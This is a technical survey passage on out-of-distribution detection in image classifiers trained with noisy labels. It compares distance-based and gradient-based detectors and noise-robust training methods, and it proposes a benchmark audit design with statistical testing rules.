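|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 36.8% | 36.8% | 9.8% |
| GradNorm | 51.9% | 36.6% | 9.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 46.5% | 35.5% | 7.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 34.7% | 33.5% | 7.9% |
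| ViM | 35.9% | 32.1% | 8.2% |
| Gram | 54.9% | 31.3% | 9.7% |

Gram does worst alone on CIFAR-100 but best when paired with MSP. It is evidently poor at finding errors but detects OOD images that MSP misses. GradNorm adds almost nothing to MSP on either dataset, possibly because both respond mainly to uncertain predictions. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis is the most useful addition to MSP and Gram barely helps, so the best pairing depends on the network and the data.

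The gains are much smaller for near-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, the best partner in the table lowers the figure only from 20.2% to 19.7%.

These numbers are also optimistic. DS-AURC uses the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, chosen on the test data, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. Li, Sha and colleagues ran a more realistic test, choosing the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set and then applying them to MNIST. They measured F1, which balances the share of accepted images that are correct against the share of ID images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. MSP alone scored 24.4, and ReAct, a detector that limits unusually strong activations, scored 24.9. The pair scored 26.0, compared with 31.9 when the thresholds were the best ones for the test data. Pairing still helped, but choosing thresholds without knowing what the OOD images would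 look like lowered the score by more than pairing raised it.

The main comparisons use the standard training labels. With noisy labels, a second score might help more because there are more errors to separate from OOD images, or it might help less because the noise has also degraded the features it uses. Gram, Mahalanobis and ViM seem the most promising second scores to test, since they were among the few detectors that did better than chance on ID errors in the 2024 benchmark.

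## Does training that resists label noise restore detection?

Noise-robust training can restore much of the detection performance lost to wrong labels, but not reliably. On CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, one such method cut the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour detection from 49.7% to 31.4%, but with 40% human labelling errors, it raised the FPR95 from 32.5% to 36.3%. The direct evidence covers only distance-based and output-based scores. No published study seems to have tested a gradient-based detector on classifiers trained this way.

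### The main kinds of noise-robust training

One approach models the label errors. The network predicts a probability $p_i$ for each true class, and a transition matrix converts these into probabilities for the recorded label:

$$\tilde p_j(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}T_{ij}\,p_i(x)$$

Training compares $\tilde p$ with the recorded label. With 40% uniform noise and the right matrix, the network can give a truck a probability of 1 for "truck", because the matrix turns this into 0.6 for "truck" and 0.044 for each other class, which matches how often trucks receive each label. *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness Against Label Noise* (2022) describes an early method, F-correction, which trains a network on the noisy labels, uses it to estimate the matrix and then retrains with the corrected loss. Two later methods, CM and VolMinNet, learn the matrix and the network together.

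Robust losses keep the labels unchanged but limit the gradient from labels to which the network assigns low probability. Generalised cross-entropy (GCE) is $(1-p_y^{\,q})/q$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the recorded class. It approaches cross-entropy as $q$ goes to 0 and is proportional to the mean absolute error at $q=1$. Its gradient with respect to the logits is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. Suppose a truck is labelled "frog" and the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.001. At $q=0.7$ the factor is about 0.008, so the gradient for the "frog" logit shrinks in magnitude from 0.999 to about 0.008. The drawback is that the same factor also shrinks the gradient from correctly labelled images that the network classifies poorly. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) also blends cross-entropy and absolute error.

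Sample selection trains mainly on images whose loss is small early in training. These images probably have correct labels, because networks learn the true classes first. Co-teaching trains two networks at once, and each picks small-loss images for the other to train on.

Semi-supervised relabelling discards suspect labels but keeps the images. DivideMix splits the training set by loss and uses the network's own predictions as labels for the suspect part. Many recent methods add contrastive learning, including two described in *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026). UNICON selects images evenly across classes, because small-loss selection favours easy classes. RRL maps images into a low-dimensional space and regularises the structure of that space.

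All these methods aim for accuracy. Al Azad and Ibrahim argue that loss corrections mainly fix the predicted probabilities, while distance-based detectors depend on the features, so a method can correct the probabilities and still leave the features damaged.

### Nearest neighbours after noise-robust training

The NOODLE paper tested this by training DenseNet-101 networks on CIFAR-10 with six noise-robust methods and scoring them all with nearest neighbours. The table shows FPR95 averaged over six OOD sets, with the paper's own method, NOODLE, in the last row.

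| Training | Clean labels | 10% uniform | 30% uniform | 50% uniform | 40% human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise-robust method | 21.1% | 33.8% | 36.4% | 49.7% | 32.5% |
| CM (transition matrix) | 18.3% | 18.5% | 23.9% | 31.4% | 36.3% |
| VolMinNet (transition matrix) | 15.0% | 16.6% | 27.8% | 34.0% | 37.5% |
| GCE (robust loss) | 18.6% | 20.2% | 30.8% | 39.9% | 35.8% |
| SCE (robust loss) | 19.7% | 20.7% | 39.0% | 45.2% | 34.5% |
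| DivideMix | 40.8% | 56.2% | 38.2% | 38.8% | 39.3% |
| Co-teaching | 81.9% | 75.8% | 82.0% | 83.7% | 82.1% |
| NOODLE | 14.4% | 13.3% | 19.6% | 27.3% | 27.9% |

Transition matrices work well against uniform noise. At 10% noise, CM nearly matches its result with clean labels. At 50%, it is 13 points worse than with clean labels, while the uncorrected network is 29 points worse.

In the last column, CIFAR-10N Worst, all six existing methods do worse than nearest neighbours on an uncorrected network. CM also lowers classification accuracy, which it is meant to improve, from 80.8% to 76.3%. A plausible reason is that CM uses a single matrix, which gives every truck the same chance of each error, whereas human errors depend on the image. But CM does help with the human labels in Random 1, 17% of which are wrong, where it cuts FPR95 from 35.5% to 24.7%.

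CIFAR-100N is the clearest case of accuracy improving while detection worsens. The uncorrected network has an accuracy of 52.5% and a nearest-neighbour FPR95 of 43.2%. SCE, CM, VolMinNet and GCE raise accuracy to between 58% and 61%, but they also raise FPR95 to between 46.1% (SCE) and 68.5% (GCE).

The rows for DivideMix and Co-teaching need more caution. DivideMix reaches only 81% accuracy here with clean labels, while Mao and colleagues got 96% from it with 20% of the labels wrong, on a different network. It was probably not well tuned here, which might also explain why its detection improves between 10% and 50% noise. Co-teaching reaches about 86% accuracy with both the clean and the Worst labels, the highest of any method on the Worst labels, yet it accepts over 80% of OOD images in both cases. Since its detection is this poor even with clean labels, label noise isn't what makes its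 features unsuitable for nearest neighbours.

### How NOODLE works

NOODLE, which Al Azad and Ibrahim presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adds a step that acts on the features directly.

1. It trains the classifier with a corrected loss, either a learned transition matrix that starts as the identity (CM) or SCE.
2. For each training batch, it arranges the feature vectors as the columns of a matrix $H$ and finds the $K$ directions $Q$ that capture most of them, where $K$ is usually the number of classes. It splits the features into a part inside those directions and a remainder:

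$$H_{\text{ID}}=QQ^\top H,\qquad H_{\text{OOD}}=H-H_{\text{ID}}$$

3. It adds a penalty to the loss, $\lambda\sum_n\|h_{\text{OOD}}(x_n)\|_2$, which is the total length of the remainders. Because the lengths aren't squared, the penalty pushes most remainders towards zero but tolerates a few large ones.
4. After training, it stores the normalised $h_{\text{ID}}$ vectors of the training images and scores a new image by nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance.

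Steps 2 and 3 assume that well-learned classes form a few tight clusters, which need only about as many dimensions as there are classes, and that features that fit a wrong label tend to extend outside that space. Neither step uses labels, so wrong labels can't corrupt them directly.

The published formulas project the stored vectors onto the main directions but not the new image's vector. If the part of the new image's normalised vector outside those directions has length $\rho$, its distance to every stored vector is at least $\sqrt{2-2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$. When $\rho = 0.6$, the distance is at least 0.63, however well the rest of the features match some class. The nearest-neighbour score therefore also picks up some of what ViM measures with its residual.

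NOODLE has the lowest FPR95 in every column of the table, but this doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from resisting noise. On CIFAR-10, the best version of NOODLE used a transition matrix and nearest neighbours, so the CM row shows roughly what happens without the low-rank step. That step lowers FPR95 by 3.9 points with clean labels and by 4.0 points with 50% uniform noise, so it seems to improve the detector generally, while the transition matrix provides the resistance to uniform noise. The gain is larger on the Worst labels, at 8.3 points, so the step may help more when the matrix fails.

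The main tables also show the best version of NOODLE for each dataset, which gives it an advantage over baselines with a single version. On CIFAR-100N, the best version was SCE with Mahalanobis distance, which lowered average FPR95 to 36.5% from 43.2% for plain nearest neighbours. The change varied widely between OOD sets. FPR95 fell from 28.1% to 1.8% on LSUN but rose from 11.1% to 44.7% on SVHN, and NOODLE still accepted 89% of the Places365 scenes as in-distribution.

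### Baselines that fail on clean labels

The same tables include CIDER and SSD+, which train features specifically for distance scores. Both are near or below chance even with clean CIFAR-10 labels:

| Method | Clean CIFAR-10, original or earlier test | Clean CIFAR-10, NOODLE tables |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER | FPR95 13.0%, AUROC 97.3% | FPR95 98.0%, AUROC 48.6% |
| SSD+ | FPR95 14.6%, AUROC 97.4% | FPR95 99.1%, AUROC 48.4% |

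The earlier figures for both come from *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022), which introduced CIDER and used a ResNet-18. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021), the original paper on SSD+, reports an AUROC of 99.9% with SVHN as the OOD set, compared with 62.4% in the NOODLE tables. The NOODLE averages cover the same five OOD sets as those in the CIDER paper, plus FashionMNIST, and one extra test set can't explain a gap this large.

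Al Azad and Ibrahim used DenseNet-101 instead of the usual ResNet-18 and acknowledge that both methods may need more tuning. The training settings may also matter. The CIDER paper trained for 500 passes through the data with batches of 512 images, while the NOODLE experiments on CIFAR-10N used 100 passes and batches of 64.

CIDER has an FPR95 of 98.8% and an AUROC of 29.8% at 10%, 30% and 50% uniform noise. Because its detection is no better than chance at all three levels, these results can't show whether label noise harms it. The accuracies also point to a training or evaluation fault. CIDER's accuracy falls from 94% with clean labels to 25% on CIFAR-10N Aggregate, where only 9% of the labels are wrong and ordinary cross-entropy training still reaches 90%.

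Other entries contain errors that affect the comparison:

- The main table gives Mahalanobis an average AUROC of 82.9% with clean labels and 80.6% with the Worst labels. The supplement gives 95.5% and 89.3%. On the first pair, label noise costs 2 points, and on the second it costs 6.
- The supplement's Mahalanobis results for Worst and Aggregate are identical on all six OOD sets, though the two classifiers have accuracies of 81% and 90%. At least one row must be wrong.
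- SCE has an FPR95 of 34.5% on Worst in the main table and 25.6% in the supplement, which would beat NOODLE's 27.9%. The supplement lists almost the same numbers for LSUN and iSUN in that row, so a copying mistake may explain the lower figure.
- The main text describes the network behind plain nearest neighbours as trained with a supervised contrastive loss. The supplement describes a cross-entropy network shared by all the post-hoc detectors but gives the same nearest-neighbour results.

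If the network in the first row of the big table used contrastive training, the fall in its FPR95 from 49.7% to 31.4% at 50% noise reflects a change of training objective as well as the correction for noise. SNN, a related neighbour-based detector trained with cross-entropy, had an FPR95 of 66.0% at the same noise rate, so the transition matrix probably does help, but how much is uncertain.

### Seven learners scored by energy

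Mao and colleagues tested a different group of methods with a different score. They trained classifiers with seven recent noise-robust learners, which mostly combine sample selection, relabelling and contrastive learning, then froze each network and scored it mainly by energy. They used no OOD images for training, tuning or choosing checkpoints. These are the results on CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform noise:

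| Learner | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3% | 76.1% | 63.9% |
| UNICON | 77.6% | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| PSSCL | 77.0% | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| DivideMix | 75.6% | 76.8% | 60.4% |
| LongReMix | 75.5% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| RRL | 74.6% | 47.8% | 56.6% |
| L2B | 58.4% | 68.4% | 60.3% |

Excluding L2B, whose accuracy is much lower, the learners are within 5 points of one another in accuracy but range from 47.8% to 77.4% in near-OOD AUROC. RRL accounts for almost all of that range, since the other five are within 2 points of each other. The far-OOD results are better evidence that learners with similar accuracy can differ in detection, because they range from 60.4% to 76.1% even without RRL, and ProMix, the most accurate learner, is near the bottom.

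The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise, where ProMix has higher accuracy than UNICON (97.3% versus 93.7%) but a lower far-OOD AUROC (82.0% versus 92.9%).

RRL's failure might be due more to the score than to its features. Its near-OOD AUROC is between 39% and 54% in all five CIFAR-10 settings, and a network can hardly do that badly at 96% accuracy without a systematic cause. RRL trains its features contrastively, so a distance in feature space would be the natural score for it. Mao and colleagues tried such scores in some tests but published no results for individual learners.

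#### Real label errors

On Food-101N, by contrast, RRL has the best accuracy (85.0%) and the best far-OOD AUROC (97.7%), and it ties with L2B for the best FPR95 (10.4%). So the most accurate method can also be the best at detection. Accuracy and detection agree less well among the less accurate methods. ProMix has the lowest accuracy (56.9%) but an AUROC of 94.2%. The test is also fairly easy, since house numbers and handwritten digits look nothing like food.

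On Animal-10N, UNICON has the best AUROC (87.2%) with the second-lowest accuracy (71.7%). ProMix has the best accuracy (84.1%) and an AUROC of 83.0%.

The CIFAR-10N results are hard to trust. Five of the six learners have exactly the same AUROC on Aggregate and Random 1, to a tenth of a point, even though their accuracies differ and the label sets have noise rates of 9% and 17%. One such match could be chance. Five suggest that somebody copied a column or scored the same networks twice. (DivideMix has a similar duplicate on CIFAR-10, where its far-OOD AUROC and FPR95 are both identical for 90% uniform and 40% class-conditional noise.)

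Most of the results are single runs, as Mao and colleagues point out, so small differences between learners mean little. More fundamentally, the main comparison gives no detection results for ordinary training on the same noisy labels. It shows that some noise-robust learners leave a much better detector than others, but not how many of them improve on ordinary training.

### Virtual Margin Regularization

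Mao and colleagues also tried to repair the overlap between ID errors and OOD inputs that they call uncertainty collapse. Virtual Margin Regularization (VMR) is an extra loss term that can be added to an existing learner. It starts from the images whose labels the learner already trusts. From their features, it generates artificial outliers in sparsely populated regions or between classes, and it trains the network to give these outliers a higher energy than the real images. The full loss is

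$$L=L_{\text{learner}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{outlier}}$$

The method needs neither real OOD images nor information about which images the network gets wrong. The detector is still the ordinary energy score.

Adding VMR to PSSCL on CIFAR-10 gave these far-OOD results:

| Label noise | AUROC, PSSCL | AUROC with VMR | FPR95, PSSCL | FPR95 with VMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform | 93.4% | 95.8% | 24.0% | 18.3% |
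| 50% uniform | 92.3% | 95.9% | 26.4% | 19.6% |
| 80% uniform | 87.8% | 91.0% | 31.1% | 26.3% |
| 40% class-conditional | 87.5% | 93.7% | 33.8% | 22.3% |

Accuracy also rose, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. The gains are useful but limited. PSSCL was already among the best learners for far-OOD detection, and Mao and colleagues say near-OOD detection improved less consistently. They report no equivalent results for CIFAR-100, where the learners did worst. The largest reported gain, 13.6 points on CIFAR-10N Aggregate, is measured from a baseline that is one of the duplicated AUROCs.

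It is also unclear whether VMR repairs damage from label noise in particular, because training a network to separate ID features from artificial outliers by energy should help an energy detector whether or not the labels are noisy. Applying VMR to the same learner with clean labels would settle this. If the gain were just as large, VMR would be a good way to train for energy-based detection in general, not a specific remedy for label noise.

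### Training images from unknown classes

So far, all the wrong labels have been on images of known classes. In web data, many training images belong to no known class, and most noise-robust methods weren't designed for them.

Feng, Sebe and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Open-set Noise*, compared two versions of this problem. In the "easy" version, unknown-class images get random labels. In the "hard" version, each unknown class gets the label of the most similar known class, as if every picture of a tractor were labelled "truck". They measured detection with MSP on a dataset made from CIFAR-100, using some of its classes as known and others as unknown:

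| Unknown-class images | Accuracy, random labels | AUROC, random labels | Accuracy, similar labels | AUROC, similar labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84.6% | 80.4% | 87.2% | 77.0% |
| 40% | 71.4% | 75.4% | 82.9% | 66.4% |

Labelling unknown images as a similar class harms accuracy less than labelling them randomly, but it harms detection more. This is probably because a network trained on tractors labelled as trucks can still recognise trucks almost as well, but learns to be confident about tractors, which it should reject. With random labels, it learns nothing consistent about tractors, so it has less reason to be confident about them. In a second experiment, with a simple classifier on top of a fixed pre-trained network, detection even improved as the share of randomly labelled unknown images grew.

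Robust losses didn't help. When 40% of the images came from unknown classes and carried similar labels, AUROC was 66.4% for ordinary cross-entropy, 65.1% for SCE and 63.9% for GCE. This is expected, because robust losses protect only against surprising labels, and "truck" is not a surprising label for a tractor.

In *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) deliberately added a large collection of unknown-class images to the training data and gave each a new random label in every pass. The network cannot memorise these changing labels, which on average push its predictions for unfamiliar images towards equal probabilities. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, the method raised accuracy from 77.9% to 86.3% and MSP's average AUROC from 54.6% to 96.7%.

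Outlier exposure, an older method that trains for equal probabilities on the extra images, left accuracy at 78.1% but raised AUROC to 94.2%. Detection can therefore recover almost completely without any recovery in accuracy. These results aren't comparable with NOODLE's or VMR's, because the two methods that produced them see a large set of real outliers during training. The starting AUROC is also unusually low. MSP had an AUROC of 80% at the same noise rate in the 2024 benchmark by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, although that was a best-case result.

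Wu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *NGC*, tackled wrong labels and images from unknown classes together. Their method links each training image to its nearest neighbours in feature space and corrects labels by spreading predictions along the links. It then drops low-confidence images and keeps only the largest connected group in each class. To detect OOD inputs, it uses the cosine similarity between a new image's features and the nearest class mean. The class means are computed from the selected images alone, so the selection protects both the training and the detector. They found that applying MSP, ODIN or Mahalanobis to a model trained with DivideMix gave unsatisfactory results in this setting.

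### Why the studies seem to disagree

Al Azad and Ibrahim's results suggest that noise-robust training helps against uniform noise, while those of Mao and colleagues suggest that it is unreliable. But the two studies share only one learner, DivideMix, and never apply the same score to it. With 50% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, DivideMix has an AUROC of 92.6% with nearest neighbours in the first study and a far-OOD AUROC of 77.2% with energy in the second. The distance-based score may explain the gap, but the networks and OOD sets also differ, and the first study's DivideMix seems to have been poorly trained. A simple way to isolate the effect of the score would be to run both scores on one DivideMix network.

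The two studies also test different kinds of learners. The first study's successes come from transition matrices and robust losses, but none of the seven learners in the second relies mainly on either. Mao and colleagues' finding that accurate learners can be poor detectors doesn't contradict the good results for CM under uniform noise, and those results don't carry over to ProMix or RRL.

The choice of metric can reverse a comparison even within one study. On Food-101N, DivideMix has a better AUROC than ProMix (95.1% against 94.2%) but a worse FPR95 (22.4% against 17.9%). Comparing FPR95 between studies is even riskier, because Al Azad and Ibrahim treat ID images as the positive class, while Mao and colleagues treat OOD images as positive for AUROC and may do the same for FPR95.

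### What might happen to gradient-based detectors?

The known formulas allow a rough prediction for GradNorm. Under 40% uniform noise, an ordinary network that hasn't memorised the errors makes less confident predictions, which lower GradNorm's output factor. A correct transition matrix should prevent this drop if the detector uses the probabilities from before the matrix is applied. GCE has nearly the same effect. At $q=0.7$, the prediction that minimises its expected loss is proportional to each label's frequency raised to the power $1/(1-q)$, which gives "truck" a probability of about 0.998.

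Both methods should therefore bring the output factor for clear ID images back close to its maximum. This would help GradNorm only if the network didn't also become more confident on OOD images. A loss that rewards confident predictions could easily raise confidence on both, and feature size would then largely determine the ranking. Neither a transition matrix nor a robust loss directly controls feature size, so GradNorm could still fail on a network whose accuracy had fully recovered.

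## What would a full audit of both families have to test?

A full audit would run several distance-based and several gradient-based detectors on the same set of classifiers, trained on both clean and noisy labels, with both ordinary and noise-robust methods. Nobody seems to have published one. The 2024 benchmark by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues comes closest, but it tests nine distance-based detectors and only one gradient-based detector, GradNorm, and uses only classifiers with ordinary training. Mao and colleagues tested noise-robust learners in 2026, but mainly with the energy score. They omit the details of their checks with other detectors and leave a full audit of both families to future work.

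### What existing studies cover

In this table, "real" noise means errors by human annotators or automatic labelling.

| Detector | Noise tested with training not designed to resist it | Noise-robust training tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Real, class-conditional, uniform | DivideMix, NOODLE |
| Nearest neighbours | Real, class-conditional, uniform | Six methods, NOODLE |
| Relative Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis ensemble, Gram, ViM, SHE, OpenMax, KL Matching | Real, class-conditional, uniform | No published figures |
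| SNN | Real, uniform | None |
| SSD+, CIDER | Real, uniform, but both also failed on clean labels | None |
| Mahalanobis++ | None | None |
| GradNorm | Real, class-conditional, uniform | None |
| GradPCA | Uniform | None |
| GradOrth, low-dimensional gradients, GAIA, GROOD, FOLD | None | None |

Two studies from 2025 fill some of the gaps. Al Azad and Ibrahim added most of the noise-robust results for nearest neighbours. Seleznova and colleagues added results for GradPCA, whose average AUROC fell to 60.4% at 50% noise and to chance level at 80%. However, they ran no other detectors on the same networks.

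### What the gap leaves open

GradNorm's poor results don't show how well gradient-based detectors in general perform under label noise. GradNorm's score depends on the size of the last-layer gradient, while GradPCA's depends on the gradient's direction. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) describes a detector that computes gradients for a "confounding" label, one unlike any label used in training. It measures the squared length of each layer's gradient and treats a large gradient as a sign of an OOD input, whereas GradNorm treats it as a sign of an ID input. Label noise could affect these three scores differently.

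The same gradient method can give very different results depending on which layer's gradients it uses. On a ResNet-34 trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels, GradPCA had an AUROC of 44.2% with gradients from the first block of layers, 96.4% with the third and 91.4% with the fourth.

Seleznova and colleagues group detectors in a way that may be more useful than the split between distances and gradients. One group checks whether an input fits a regular pattern in the training data, and the other looks for abnormal behaviour. Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and GradPCA are in the first group and tend to do best on pre-trained networks. Energy, ODIN and GAIA are in the second and do comparatively better on networks trained from scratch. An audit with one detector per family could easily mistake this difference for one between distances and gradients.

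Detector rankings measured with clean labels may not hold with noisy ones. In the 2024 benchmark's best-case CIFAR-10 results, GradNorm ranks 19th of 20 with clean labels, 7th with 40% human noise and last with 40% uniform noise. The same four distance-based detectors take the top four places in all three cases, so the top of the ranking may be more stable than the rest. But these results cover only ordinary training, and noise-robust training can change the features again.

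### The design and its size

The 2024 benchmark comprised 55,440 evaluations, one for each combination of 396 classifiers, 20 detectors and 7 OOD sets. The full audit proposed here keeps the benchmark's 22 label sets and three architectures. It adds three noise-robust training methods, starts each network from both random and pre-trained weights, and uses five random seeds instead of three. It also replaces most of the output-based detectors with gradient-based ones, keeping the total at 20.

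| | First stage | Full audit |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | CIFAR-10: clean, 17% and 40% human noise, 17% and 40% uniform noise | All 22 label sets |
| Training methods | Ordinary, CM, DivideMix | Ordinary and three noise-robust methods |
| Networks | ResNet-18 and ResNet-20, from scratch | Three architectures, with and without pre-training |
| Seeds | 5 | 5 |
| Checkpoints | Early and final | Early and final |
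| Detectors | 12 | 20 |
| OOD sets | 2 near, 4 far | 7, near and far |
| Training runs | 150 | 2,640 |
| Evaluations | 21,600 | 739,200 |

The full audit would be about 13 times the size of the 2024 benchmark, so it makes sense to start smaller. Training would probably use the most compute. The training runs in the 2024 benchmark total 59,400 passes through the data. At 100 passes per run, the first stage would need 15,000, about a quarter as many, and on small images. It would use somewhat more compute than this count suggests, because DivideMix trains two networks at once.

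The first stage could include five distance-based detectors (Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++, relative Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and Gram) and five gradient-based ones (GradNorm, GradOrth, GradPCA, GAIA and the confounding-label detector), plus MSP and energy. Every detector would run on every classifier, so that differences between networks couldn't explain differences between detectors. In Al Azad and Ibrahim's results on Animal-10N, nearest neighbours accepted 70% of OOD images, while SNN, a closely related detector, accepted 31%. The two may have used differently trained networks, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the score.

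The audit includes a second network because GradNorm is already close to chance on a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained on clean labels. It did much better on the smaller ResNet-20 that Huang and colleagues used, so a drop under label noise could be measured there.

The first stage includes CM because it did well against uniform noise, and DivideMix because it links the results of Al Azad and Ibrahim to those of Mao and colleagues. Both methods also need to run on clean labels, to separate resistance to noise from a general improvement. Zhang and colleagues found that data augmentation helps OOD detection, and noise-robust learners often use more of it than ordinary training does, so at least some ordinary training runs should use the same augmentation as the noise-robust learners.

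For CIFAR-10, the audit could use OpenOOD's usual two near-OOD and four far-OOD sets. Other training sets, such as Clothing1M, have no standard near-OOD set. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* offers a way to choose one without using detector scores. It uses image features from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to measure how far each OOD set is from the training set, then sorts the sets into near, middle and far groups.

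The images in Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets, come from ImageNet, so a network pre-trained on ImageNet has already learned those classes. To test pre-trained networks, the audit needs OOD classes that are absent from both the pre-training data and the in-distribution training data.

Changing the set-up labels requires no extra training. For each detector that uses labels at set-up, the audit would compute the statistics twice on the same network and training images, once with the noisy labels and once with the correct ones. It could then repeat this with a small clean set, which might suit GradPCA better than Mahalanobis. On ImageNet, GradPCA had an AUROC of 90.3% when its set-up used 10% of the training images (about 130 per class), compared with 90.2% in its standard version. A clean CIFAR-10 validation set of 1,000 images has a similar number per class, 100.

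### Controls that identify causes

A table of AUROCs would show which detectors lose performance but not why. A few extra scores on the same networks would help.

The audit should score GradNorm's feature factor and output factor separately as well as together. This would show whether label noise mainly affects the size of the features or the network's confidence.

The audit would have to compare each gradient-based detector with a similar score that uses no gradients. Igoe and colleagues already provide one for GradNorm by multiplying the feature factor by the negative energy. For GradPCA, the audit could apply the same method to class averages of features instead of gradients. For the confounding-label detector, it could use the squared length of each layer's activations. *Probing the Purview* made a similar comparison with clean labels and found that gradients separated ID from OOD inputs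 better than activations did.

A full audit would have to test detectors on features learned without labels. Label noise can't affect a nearest-neighbour detector that uses such features, because no labels enter its training or set-up. It can affect a Mahalanobis detector on the same features only through the class statistics. DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, could supply these features, and OpenOOD v1.5 already supports it. But DINOv2 was trained on far more images than a CIFAR-10 classifier, so a fairer control would train the same small network as the classifier on the CIFAR-10 images alone, without their labels.

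A full audit would have to compare standard GradPCA with GradPCA-Batch, which finds the main directions from individual gradients instead of class averages. If label noise hurts the standard version more, the class averages are a likely cause.

| Result with noisy labels | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only GradNorm's output factor gets worse | Confidence is the problem, so a transition matrix or robust loss may help |
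| GradNorm's feature factor gets worse | Correcting the predicted probabilities won't be enough |
| Gradient-based detectors lose less than their counterparts | Gradients contain useful information that survives the noise |
| Gradient-based detectors do no better than their counterparts | The cheaper scores are good enough |
| Correct set-up labels restore Mahalanobis | Relabelling for set-up could avoid retraining the network |
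| Correct set-up labels make little difference | Most of the damage is in the network |
| Nearest neighbours does better with label-free features | A separate network should handle detection |

If several kinds of gradient-based detectors all performed worse than the distance-based ones across networks and training methods, it would be reasonable to conclude that gradient-based detectors are generally worse under label noise. But if GradPCA did about as well as Mahalanobis while GradNorm and GAIA failed, the distinction that Seleznova and colleagues draw would explain more of the results than whether a detector uses distances or gradients.

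### Rules for running and reporting it

Repeated runs are essential because results can vary widely between runs. On the three single-worker CIFAR-10N label sets, which have almost the same noise rate, Al Azad and Ibrahim's FPR95 for nearest neighbours was 35.5%, 32.0% and 27.3%. SNN was better than nearest neighbours on the first set (29.9%) and worse on the third (34.3%), so a study with one run on only one of these sets could have found either method better.

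The audit should report the typical result and the spread as well as the best result, because the best result tends to rise with the number of classifiers tested, even if none of the methods improves. Rankings can also depend on how results are averaged across OOD sets. With 40% human noise, GradNorm ranks 7th by the median over OOD sets but 18th by the mean. Auditors should therefore choose the main summary statistic before seeing any results, and publish the result for every OOD set. They should also report separately how well each detector distinguishes OOD inputs from misclassified ID inputs.

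No detector should be tuned on test data. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used six of 12 ImageNet classes for tuning and the other six for testing. This keeps the test images out of tuning, but the two groups come from the same source and look alike. The split also helped only detectors with something to tune, such as $k$ in nearest neighbours. Mahalanobis and GradNorm had nothing to tune. A simple alternative is to use each detector's published settings or tune on ID images alone. GradPCA would need a fixed choice of layer, since Seleznova and colleagues found that the best layer doesn't transfer reliably between networks and recommend choosing it by experiment.

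Each detector should come close to its published result on clean labels before any run with noisy labels. That check would have caught the near-chance scores for SSD+ and CIDER. Auditors should set the tolerance in advance, perhaps two AUROC points on the same network and OOD sets. A detector that misses the target should stay out of the noisy comparison until someone finds the reason.

The audit should also set the acceptance threshold before testing. The threshold for FPR95 is usually set on the ID test images, which a deployed system wouldn't have. The audit could instead choose the threshold that accepts 95% of ID validation images, then report how many ID and OOD test images that threshold accepts. Choosing it this way requires no class labels, so label noise doesn't interfere.

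### The almost stochastic order test

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compare detectors with the almost stochastic order (ASO) test, which uses the whole distribution of results instead of just the averages. Suppose detector A has AUROCs of 80, 84 and 88 in three runs, and detector B has 82, 83 and 84. A would *stochastically dominate* B if it were at least as good at every position in these sorted lists. Here A is 2 points worse at the first position, but 1 and 4 points better at the other two.

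The test measures how badly this violates dominance. If $q_A(t)$ and $q_B(t)$ are the AUROCs at quantile $t$, the violation ratio is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\int_{q_A<q_B}\big(q_A(t)-q_B(t)\big)^2\,dt}{\int_0^1\big(q_A(t)-q_B(t)\big)^2\,dt}$$

In the example, the ratio is 4/(4 + 1 + 16), or about 0.19. A ratio of 0 means that A dominates completely, and 1 means that B does. Three runs are too few to trust the 0.19, so the test reports an upper bound, $\varepsilon_{\min}$, that allows for the limited sample. A bound below 0.5 counts in favour of A.

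Because these are upper bounds, the test can fail to favour either side. That happened when Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared ViM's failure detection with its OOD detection and got values of 0.86 in one direction and 0.65 in the other.

ASO doesn't assume a normal distribution, which suits AUROCs from a mix of networks. But it doesn't pair the two detectors' results on each classifier, so it can miss a small, consistent advantage when the classifiers vary a lot. It also doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The early and final checkpoints of one run aren't independent, so counting them as two results overstates the evidence.

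*A Systematic Analysis* uses ranks instead. It applies the Friedman test to check whether the detectors' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. It then compares the detectors in pairs, correcting for the number of comparisons, and groups those whose ranks don't differ significantly. Ranks are suited to identifying the best detectors, but they don't show how large the differences are.

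A more direct way to measure how much label noise harms a detector is to subtract its AUROC with noisy training labels from its AUROC with clean ones, keeping the architecture, training method and seed the same. The audit can then compare these drops between detectors and give a confidence interval, treating each pair of clean and noisy training runs as one observation. It should report the AUROCs under noisy labels alongside the drops.

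### OpenOOD as a starting point

OpenOOD is the obvious software to build on. By May 2024, its repository supported more than 50 methods, though that total includes training methods and data augmentation as well as post-hoc detectors. Version 1.5 can evaluate a model with a few lines of code, has a public leaderboard, and covers ImageNet and large pre-trained models such as CLIP and DINOv2.

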